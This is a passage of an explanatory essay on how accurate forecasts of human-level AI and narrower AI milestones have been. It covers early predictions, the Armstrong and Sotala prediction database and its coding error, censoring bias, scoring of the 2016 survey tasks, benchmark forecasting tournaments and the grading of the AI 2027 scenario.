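A survey can show what AI researchers expect, but not whether they are good at predicting AGI. To find out, we can look at psychological research on expert judgement and at the published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, which go back to the 1950s. Few of the predicted dates have passed, and people have drawn some wrong conclusions from the predictions.

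### When expert judgement is reliable

How well experts judge depends largely on the task. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, drew on research by the psychologists James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein to list the conditions that help. Experts do best when similar problems recur in a regular pattern, when they can break a problem into parts, and when they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow will know within a day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of such forecasts a year.

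AGI has never arrived before, so experts have no past cases in which to find a pattern. Some related quantities, such as computing power, follow regular trends, but an expert still has to judge how much computing power AGI needs. Feedback is even scarcer, because a researcher who says in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2045 may retire before finding out. Breaking the problem into parts requires a list of the parts, which a theory of intelligence would supply. Armstrong and Sotala thought AGI prediction clearly met only one condition, that people expect and tolerate errors.

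They thought experts could predict better by breaking the problem into the smallest parts they could and practising on related questions that can be answered sooner. They also cited Philip Tetlock's work on political experts, which found that people make better forecasts when they pay attention to evidence and are willing to revise their theories. By that standard, someone who has staked a career on one route to AGI, or on its impossibility, is a poor source for a timeline estimate.

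AI researchers who train neural networks see the results within hours or weeks and can try again, so their hunches about what will work next month deserve respect. But this experience gives them no practice at predicting events decades away. Armstrong and Sotala note that managers often estimate a project's length quite well, as long as they are not directly involved in it. Most people who answer surveys about AGI, by contrast, are involved in AI research.

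Even a good manager is estimating work that people already know how to do. Armstrong and Sotala call such work "grind" and contrast it with "insight", which needs a new idea. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, although they can state exactly what remains to be proved. AGI forecasters make predictions without being able to state exactly what remains to be done.

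Superforecasters have practice at forecasting, which AI researchers lack, but mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a long forecasting tournament held in 2022, found only limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI or to distant dates.

### The famous early dates

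*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces many of the best-known predictions to their original sources. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. In 1960 Simon said machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do."

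Muehlhauser points out that Simon expected people to still hold some jobs in 1980, because they would keep a comparative advantage in work such as handling objects in untidy surroundings or dealing with customers face to face. This makes his economic forecast less extreme, but it doesn't make his technical claim any more accurate, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do all of them.

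Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, his prediction should have come true by the end of the 1990s, but it didn't.

A more extreme prediction attributed to Minsky is probably unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, but Minsky denied saying it. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot called Shakey could explore the Moon for months, although the robot could barely get along a straight corridor.

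Between 1962 and 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good pushed his AI forecast back by sixteen years, twice the time that had passed. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be designing better machines and taking over the hardest scientific problems by 1978. By 1970 his guess for a machine that far surpassed any human thinker was 1994, give or take ten years.

Other prominent people were more cautious. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, said in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. By 1977 John McCarthy, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, was giving a range of "five to 500 years". Nobody can show that this forecast was too optimistic until 2477, and such a wide range is little help to anyone making plans.

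### A database of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala wanted a larger sample than a few famous quotations. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. If they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If they gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he left it unadjusted. Some of this required guesswork. For example, "within a hundred years" might be a range with a midpoint fifty years away or a deadline a hundred years away.

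The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala counted 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) as falling between 16 and 25 years ahead.

A cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check the prediction during their career. Another theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this theory because only 12 of the 55 predictions they tested fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

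The tendency to predict human-level AI in about twenty years isn't necessarily a sign of bad forecasting, because the expected wait for a missing idea can stay at twenty years until somebody finds it. But someone who gives the same answer for decades should be able to explain why nothing they learned in that time changed it.

### The column that did not mean "expert"

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, but this finding came from an error that Katja Grace reported on the AI Impacts blog in 2016. People have often quoted the finding as evidence that AI researchers have no special knowledge of timelines.

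Grace noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. Eight columns recorded how people had reached their predictions, for example by extrapolating a trend or making a philosophical argument. One of these, "expert authority", seems to have covered experts who gave a date from intuition without explaining it, and non-experts who relied on what experts said. 62 predictions had that label and 33 did not, which exactly matches the paper's counts of "experts" and "non-experts".

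An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could therefore count as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, who helped devise the formula for universal intelligence, was in the non-expert group, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was in the expert group. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three other people were in both groups because they had made more than one prediction and given reasons for only some of them.

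In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction. He had coded the data to mean one thing, but because of a misunderstanding the paper treated it as meaning another. He added that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data. According to MIRI's *Revisions*, the institute added a warning to its copy of the paper in October 2017. But readers may still find the false result elsewhere, because *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had already repeated it.

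Armstrong then compared the predictions again, this time by the predictors' actual fields:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups of only 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. If those were the group sizes, the 13% for "others" is a single prediction. Still, AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away.

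The new figures show only that the groups gave different dates. Most of those dates are still in the future, so we can't yet conclude that AI researchers predict more accurately than anyone else. Even if the original finding had been correct, it would have been weak evidence against expertise, because non-experts may get their dates from experts.

### What researchers said when somebody asked them

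In 1972, soon after the most famous optimistic predictions, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered a poll. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results the following year, though AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

One question asked how long it would take to build computers with adult human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% of respondents chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. (Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, print the results as percentages that add up to only 62. Those numbers look like head counts, and they imply similar shares.)

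The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. That may be too high, because the poll seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who thought 35 would have had to round. Even so, *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) found that almost every later survey had given a shorter median wait, typically 30 to 40 years. The poll contradicts the popular story that early AI researchers all thought success was imminent. It doesn't prove that the researchers of 1972 were good forecasters, since the 50-year answers have now failed as well.

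Anyone relying on published predictions would have missed this. The original MIRI dataset counted Michie's whole poll as one prediction and apparently included it again under other names. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version, which leaves out surveys, duplicates and some entries that the compilers had collected in a biased way. Only six of its 65 predictions are from before 1980, and all six put AI less than thirty years away. Michie's poll is much better evidence of what researchers thought at the time, because 63 people answered its question about dates.

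A later poll also showed more doubt than the published predictions. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 123 people said when they expected machines to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% chose more than fifty years and 41% chose "never". In the cleaned database, AI researchers' published predictions since 2000 have a median of 2051. The poll's "every aspect" standard is demanding, which probably explains part of the difference.

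### Why early dates get into print

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to write about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it by 2050 will mention it, but the other five may not, because they don't expect it to exist by then. Someone who searches the books for predictions will find only early dates.

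The people collecting predictions can make this worse. Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet on whether a computer would pass for a human in conversation (the Turing test) by 2029. The original database recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but not Kapor's "no".

AI Impacts compared published statements with surveys of similar people and estimated that these biases make the median published date too early by less than a decade. Surveys avoid much of the problem, since people can answer them without having anything striking to say. But they don't avoid the bias from optimists choosing to work on AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests this could make forecasts too early by "roughly decades". That estimate is very rough and relies heavily on the gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers. The gap might also exist because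 AGI researchers know more about the problem.

The predictions in the database also come largely from a narrow social circle. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from the first AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists who met online in the 1990s, or from interviews that one person, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. A search focused on machine-learning researchers might have found quite different dates.

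He also found only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992. He concluded that the AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems for narrow tasks. So the record doesn't support the claim that every generation of AI researchers has promised human-level AI within twenty years. Some researchers may still have expected it that soon, but after the failures of the 1960s they had good reason not to say so publicly.

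### Why every failure so far is in the same direction

A prediction of AGI can fail because AGI has not arrived by the predicted date or because it arrives long before. Until AGI arrives, only the first kind of failure can happen, so all the failures on record are forecasts that were too early. Statisticians call such data censored because the outcomes of the later forecasts are still unknown.

Suppose that every ten years from 1960 to 2020, three researchers predict when AGI will arrive. One always says it is 10 years away, one says 30 and one says 90. By 2026, six of the ten-year predictions and four of the thirty-year predictions have failed. None of the ninety-year predictions has failed, because the earliest comes due in 2050. The average predicted wait is 18 years among the failed predictions and 43 years across all 21. A historian who collected only the failures would conclude that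 most researchers were optimists. If AGI then arrived in 2030, all seven ninety-year predictions would also be wrong, by 20 to 80 years.

Armstrong and Sotala overlooked this when they compared the 15 failed predictions in their database with the rest. They found a similar spread of waiting times in both sets and inferred that recent predictions probably contained the same errors as the failed ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Failed predictions should have shorter waits than the full set, as in the example. If they don't, recent predictors must be giving fewer long waits than earlier ones did, so the two generations differ.

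Comparing older and newer predictions directly is safer. When AI Impacts did this, it found that people predicted similar waits for human-level AI before and after 2000, except in the six oldest predictions, where the waits were unusually short. This is some evidence that people were not learning much from AI's progress, though most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other.

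### Which kinds of claim held up

In a 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues examined several famous predictions in detail, judging each by what people could have known at the time. One came from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers thought ten people working for two months could make a "significant advance" on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and improve themselves.

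The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who included Shannon and the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer, were about as expert as anyone could be, and their plan divided the problem into sensible parts. Armstrong and colleagues thought their forecast would have seemed the most reliable available at the time, yet the problems proved far harder than the organisers expected. The organisers had judged difficulty by what humans find hard, which Mitchell warns against. Computers could already do advanced mathematics, so they did not expect understanding English to be much harder.

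Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, made better predictions. In his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he described a pattern in which early success led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulty, and he predicted that the optimism of the time would fade the same way. He also identified specific obstacles, such as the ambiguity of ordinary language and people's unconscious use of context. Muehlhauser expected to dislike the report but concluded after reading it that Dreyfus had been largely right, for roughly the right reasons.

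Dreyfus was wrong to treat these obstacles as a limit on what computers could do. He suggested that computers might be near that limit, and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. Digital computers have since beaten the best human players at chess and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In Dreyfus's defence, Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with the methods of the 1960s.

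Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, published predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them, allowing two extra years for a prediction to come true. Of the volunteers' 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". They could not classify the rest.

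Armstrong and colleagues thought Kurzweil's score of 42% was impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. It is hard to judge whether it was without knowing how another well-informed person would have scored on the same list. They were less impressed with Kurzweil's reviews of his own record, which gave him 102 out of 108 on one count and 127 out of 147 on another. They concluded that his method, projecting trends in computing power, deserved more trust than his personal judgement.

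The specific obstacles Dreyfus identified and Kurzweil's extrapolations held up better than anyone's sense of how close human-level AI was. This fits the distinction between grind and insight, since computing power grew through steady work by many engineers. But three famous cases can't establish a rule, partly because an outsider who criticised AI in 1965 and was wrong would probably not have become a case study.

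In 1965, people could not easily have known to trust Dreyfus, who was contradicting the leading experts on their own subject. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists himself after less than 15 hours of reading, but would probably have sided with the sceptics after more than 40. He made this guess knowing how things turned out, which surely made the sceptics easier to believe.

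### What the old failures mean for forecasts today

If we push today's forecasts back because earlier experts were too optimistic, the size of the correction depends on which experts we choose. Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work within twenty years. That was 66 years ago, so the wait has been at least 3.3 times as long as he expected. The AI Impacts respondents expected in 2024 to wait 18 years for HLMI, and the same error would move their date from 2042 to about 2083. The median respondent in Michie's poll said fifty years, and 54 have passed, so using that error instead would move the date only to about 2043.

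Both corrections are minimums, because human-level AI still hasn't arrived. Simon's case also deserves less weight than its fame suggests. He and several other early optimists knew each other, and all believed that a machine that could play great chess would capture the core of human thought. Their forecasts failed together because that belief was wrong, so they provide little more evidence than a single failed forecast would.

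Today's forecasters may also share a mistaken assumption, perhaps about how far scaling can go. They have better evidence than Simon had, because they have seen far more capable systems, but they have no more feedback on AGI dates than he did. Some revise their forecasts when their reasoning changes. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, one forecaster gives a median of 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 that July and 2035 that November. Corrections to a model of AI progress caused some of these changes. Unlike Good's guesses, the dates moved in both directions, as we would expect from someone responding to evidence. But the median also moved four years within seven months, so the exact year deserves little weight.

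The old failures are therefore a better reason to widen a forecast than to move it later. Armstrong and Sotala recommended "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any AI timeline, and this advice still holds despite the error in their paper because it also rests on the lack of feedback. It applies equally to people who are sure AGI is a century away, since their forecasts have gone unrefuted mainly because nobody can check them yet.

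## Checking forecasts of AI milestones that have come due

Nobody can fully grade AGI forecasts until AGI arrives. But the people who make them also predict smaller milestones, such as when a machine will write a good school essay or what a model will score on a maths test, and many of those predictions have now come due.

### The tasks in the 2016 survey

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks as well as HLMI. At least 24 researchers estimated when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. In February 2023, Levermore (2023) checked which of the 32 tasks AI had publicly achieved. The table shows some of these tasks, along with truck driving, which came from a separate question about occupations.

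| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years (about 2020) | Done by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.6 years (about 2022) | Not done by February 2023 |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft 2 | 6 years (2022) | Not done by February 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 8 years (2024) | Not done by February 2023, probably done since |
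| Write simple Python programs from a specification | 8.2 years (2024) | Done by February 2023 |
| Write a history essay that would get high marks at school | 9.6 years (2026) | Not done by February 2023, probably done since |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Beat the best Go players after only as much practice as they have had | 17.6 years (2034) | Not done by February 2023 |

The Go question was about when a program would beat top players after training on no more games than a top human has played. Some readers nonetheless took the forecast for a spectacular failure. MIT Technology Review's *Experts predict when artificial intelligence will exceed human performance* reported that the experts had expected AI to beat people at Go by about 2027, and that DeepMind had managed it in two years rather than twelve. But DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, had probably played a hundred million games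 against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo beat Lee two months before the survey opened, and the question mentioned AlphaGo, so the respondents were not predicting a win that had already happened.

The forecasts for translation and essay writing look about right or slightly too late. Language models now translate ordinary text in the major languages at least as well as an untrained bilingual person, and they can write essays that would get high marks. The exact date they reached either milestone is hard to pin down, because the translations had to be good enough for "most types of text" and the essays had to get past plagiarism detectors.

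The truck-driving date has not yet arrived, but researchers have lost some confidence in it. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues found later dates than in 2016 for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, and an earlier date only for AI researchers.

### How to score a set of median dates

About half of a well-calibrated forecaster's milestones should arrive before their median dates, so one early arrival does not show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated. An early arrival is surprising only if the forecaster gave a very low probability to the milestone arriving by then.

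As with the old AGI predictions, counting only the misses so far gives the wrong answer. Levermore used the answers of researchers who had named years, so his medians differ a little from those in the table. He checked forecasts up to five and a half years after the survey, to allow for the year that a laboratory has to do the work under the definition of "feasible". By then, the median dates for eight tasks had passed, and AI had achieved four of them. It had also achieved six tasks before their median dates. The four overdue tasks alone would suggest that the researchers were too optimistic, but the six early ones are evidence of the opposite. The other 18 tasks were not yet due and could still have been achieved early or late.

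A fairer method is to take the probability that the researchers gave each task of arriving by the date of the check. Levermore estimated that these probabilities added up to about nine tasks, and he judged that ten had happened. He then calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the task happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Multiplying all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 would have raised the score to about 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have raised it to 0.29, so the researchers had judged the overall pace well.

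The researchers were worse at judging which tasks would come first. AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, so giving every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the researchers' score. However, Levermore rounded probabilities down, which made their errors on tasks achieved early look worse than they were. If a researcher gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he counted it as 10% at five and a half years. He also randomly shuffled the dates among the tasks once and got a much worse score of 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27, which is still worse than the researchers' score and suggests that they knew something about which tasks were closer.

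Scores also depend on how the forecasts are judged. Levermore's score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 when he changed his mind about two tasks, and he thought the number of tasks achieved could reasonably be anywhere from 7 to 15. Easy questions can also make a forecaster look better. Among his predictions for 2017, Brundage gave a 95% chance that there would be no human-level AI by the end of the year, and he called it a "freebie" when he marked himself correct.

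Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing and coding, and slower at games and robotics. The result for games may be weak evidence of ability, because Levermore could count only what laboratories had announced. A laboratory that could have built a champion player of the video game Angry Birds within a year may have chosen to prioritize other work.

Later surveys produced some odder results. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later forecast dates by 2023 and 3 had earlier ones. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, the forum version of Levermore's post, noted that within months ChatGPT could do several tasks that the 2022 respondents had put about five years away. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* said that researchers in 2023 expected AI to do simple Python programming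 in 2025, though it could probably already do so when they were asked.

The questionnaire may partly explain why these answers make the researchers look badly informed. AI Impacts kept all the old tasks on its list, whether or not it thought AI had achieved them. When asked how many years away something is, most people will assume it hasn't happened yet.

### Benchmark scores and the 2022 tournament

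Forecasters have most clearly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest to predict the best scores on several benchmarks by June 2022. Forecasters expected about 13% on MATH, which uses problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best score was 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the best score was 67.5%. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering.

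The Forecasting Research Institute asked about some of the same tests in its 2022 tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists how likely each group had thought the AI results were:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
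|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four events are related, because better language models raised all the scores together. A forecaster who underestimated language models would miss on all four, so the table is closer to one large error than to four separate ones. If the events were unrelated, multiplying the probabilities would give the whole set about one chance in 500 by the experts' forecasts and about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

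The experts did better than the superforecasters on every row. Experts in other fields also expected more from technology than the superforecasters did, and on climate this made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the climate experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the climate experts 0.60 million. Some of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore come from a general optimism about technology rather than a better understanding of AI.

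Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that extended the current trend or even assumed nothing would change. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than extending the trend.

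### Recent forecasts from the expert panel

Members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, have made similar errors more recently. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has already scored 33%, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

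A model reached the 2030 score almost five years early, but a commenter pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and a score of 14% would have meant about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. Luck can matter with so few problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right about one time in twenty, and several companies were trying for the best score, which made a lucky result more likely.

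In spring 2026, the panel forecast the time horizon of AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calculates this by timing skilled people on software tasks and finding the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

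The experts can still be right, but only if the record rises by no more than about 10% in the rest of the year. Their forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. A few weeks before the survey, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which would take the horizon to between 5.5 and 6.5 hours by December. The experts might have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but extending the recent trend would probably have given a more accurate forecast.

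### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems come close to automating all coding in early 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. Unlike most predictions of superintelligence, it included many figures that people could check along the way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, an event predicted for two years after publication would happen just over three years after it.

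Part of the shortfall came from overestimating the starting point. The scenario estimated how much AI was speeding up programmers' work. A later METR study found much less benefit than people had assumed, and the AI Futures Project admitted that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the graders said this revision, more than slower growth, explained the very low score on that measure. They added that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

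The date in the title was not the group's median either. Eli Lifland, one of the main contributors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that 2027 was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and others on the team had later ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". People who accepted that reading should have thought it about 80% likely that progress would be slower than in the scenario, so a grade of 65% is roughly what their own probabilities implied.

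By late 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

The new figure doesn't cancel the earlier grade, which covered many measures over 2025, because it is a single estimate of one quantity at one company. It is also very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. *AI 2027* had AI speeding up software research by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, so at the bottom of METR's range, actual progress would still be behind the scenario. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Lifland and colleagues about the direction of the change but worried that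 some people were overreacting. He noted that when progress is exponential, small changes in its acceleration can move dates a lot.

### Forecasts that ran too early

The best-known forecasts that predicted dates that were too early are about deploying AI. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not start its first robotaxi service until 2025, with a small fleet in one city and an employee in each car. Waymo had been carrying passengers without a driver since 2020, but only in certain areas.

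In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ them. Hinton has since said he was thinking only of image analysis, which is one part of the job. Programs have become good at reading many kinds of scan, so he was much closer to right about the technology than about hospitals' need for radiologists.

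Leaders of AI companies have also predicted when AI will outperform people in general. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Musk suggested in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. At that point, the best system still failed more than a quarter of the tasks in a test of simple computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document.

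Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Nobody can call that forecast wrong until the end of 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated the company's narrower prediction, "powerful AI" by early 2027, in terms people could check, and put its probability at about 6%.

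An older statement by Amodei has held up better. In 2023 he said that within two or three years a model might seem like a well-educated person even after an hour's conversation. Many people would say this has happened. But seeming well educated in conversation is much easier than doing almost everything better than people.

### Benchmarks against real-world effects

These cases are weaker evidence than they seem for the common view that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate its effects on the world, because different people made the two sets of forecasts. The benchmark figures are medians from panels of forecasters, while the failed deployment forecasts are famous claims by individuals, some of whom had products to sell. The more cautious forecasts that other people made about robotaxis in 2019 are largely forgotten.

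A better test is to ask the same people both kinds of question at the same time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which 421 people made predictions around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were unusually optimistic about the pace of progress.

| Measure | Value at the time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
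|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; experts' baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
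| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Contrary to the usual pattern, the forecasters did fairly well on most of the benchmarks, and their worst underestimate was of revenue, a real-world effect. However, they overestimated public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave an out-of-date starting figure. Bolder forecasters might have tripled the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, but the resulting $19.2 billion would still have been far below the outcome. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

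One year and one revenue question can't establish the opposite pattern, but they do show that "real-world effects" is too broad a category. Companies can buy access to a model within days, so revenue can grow quickly. A robotaxi service needs permits, vehicles and a very low accident rate, and replacing a radiologist means changing how a hospital works. The 2016 survey shows a similar split within technical tasks, with writing and coding coming earlier than expected and physical skills later.

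The choice of benchmarks probably also makes underestimates more common. Forecasters usually have to predict the best score so far, which can't fall. Organisers also tend to choose tests that are difficult for current models but that developers care about, and developers then work to improve those scores. Once models get nearly everything right, the organisers move on to a harder test, where the score starts low again. The questions therefore cover the period when scores on each test rise fastest. If forecasters had to predict progress on hundreds of tasks chosen at random, including neglected ones, they might look too optimistic.

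### From short-range accuracy to AGI dates

So far, these results haven't shown who has the best AGI timelines. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. The two groups were similarly accurate, and the slight advantage of those with later dates was not statistically significant.

People with the same benchmark forecasts can still disagree about AGI by decades. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference is how much they think we can infer from high scores about the distance to AGI. Even a perfect forecast of every score would not settle their disagreement, because they have no agreed theory of intelligence to connect the scores to AGI.

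The 2022 tournament found no clear link either. The participants who were most accurate on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the least accurate. This is weak evidence because it concerns risks rather than dates, and only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. Levermore also found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years do so over several decades.

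Short-range results are more useful for checking the reasons behind a timeline than for checking the date itself. Someone who expects AGI late because they think progress on coding is about to stall should move their date earlier if coding scores keep rising. But if they expect it late because they think coding scores are a poor guide to general intelligence, the same scores give them little reason to change.

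The tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030. One of its questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, and so provide almost no evidence about whose forecasts to trust for later dates.

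## Using partial models in place of a theory

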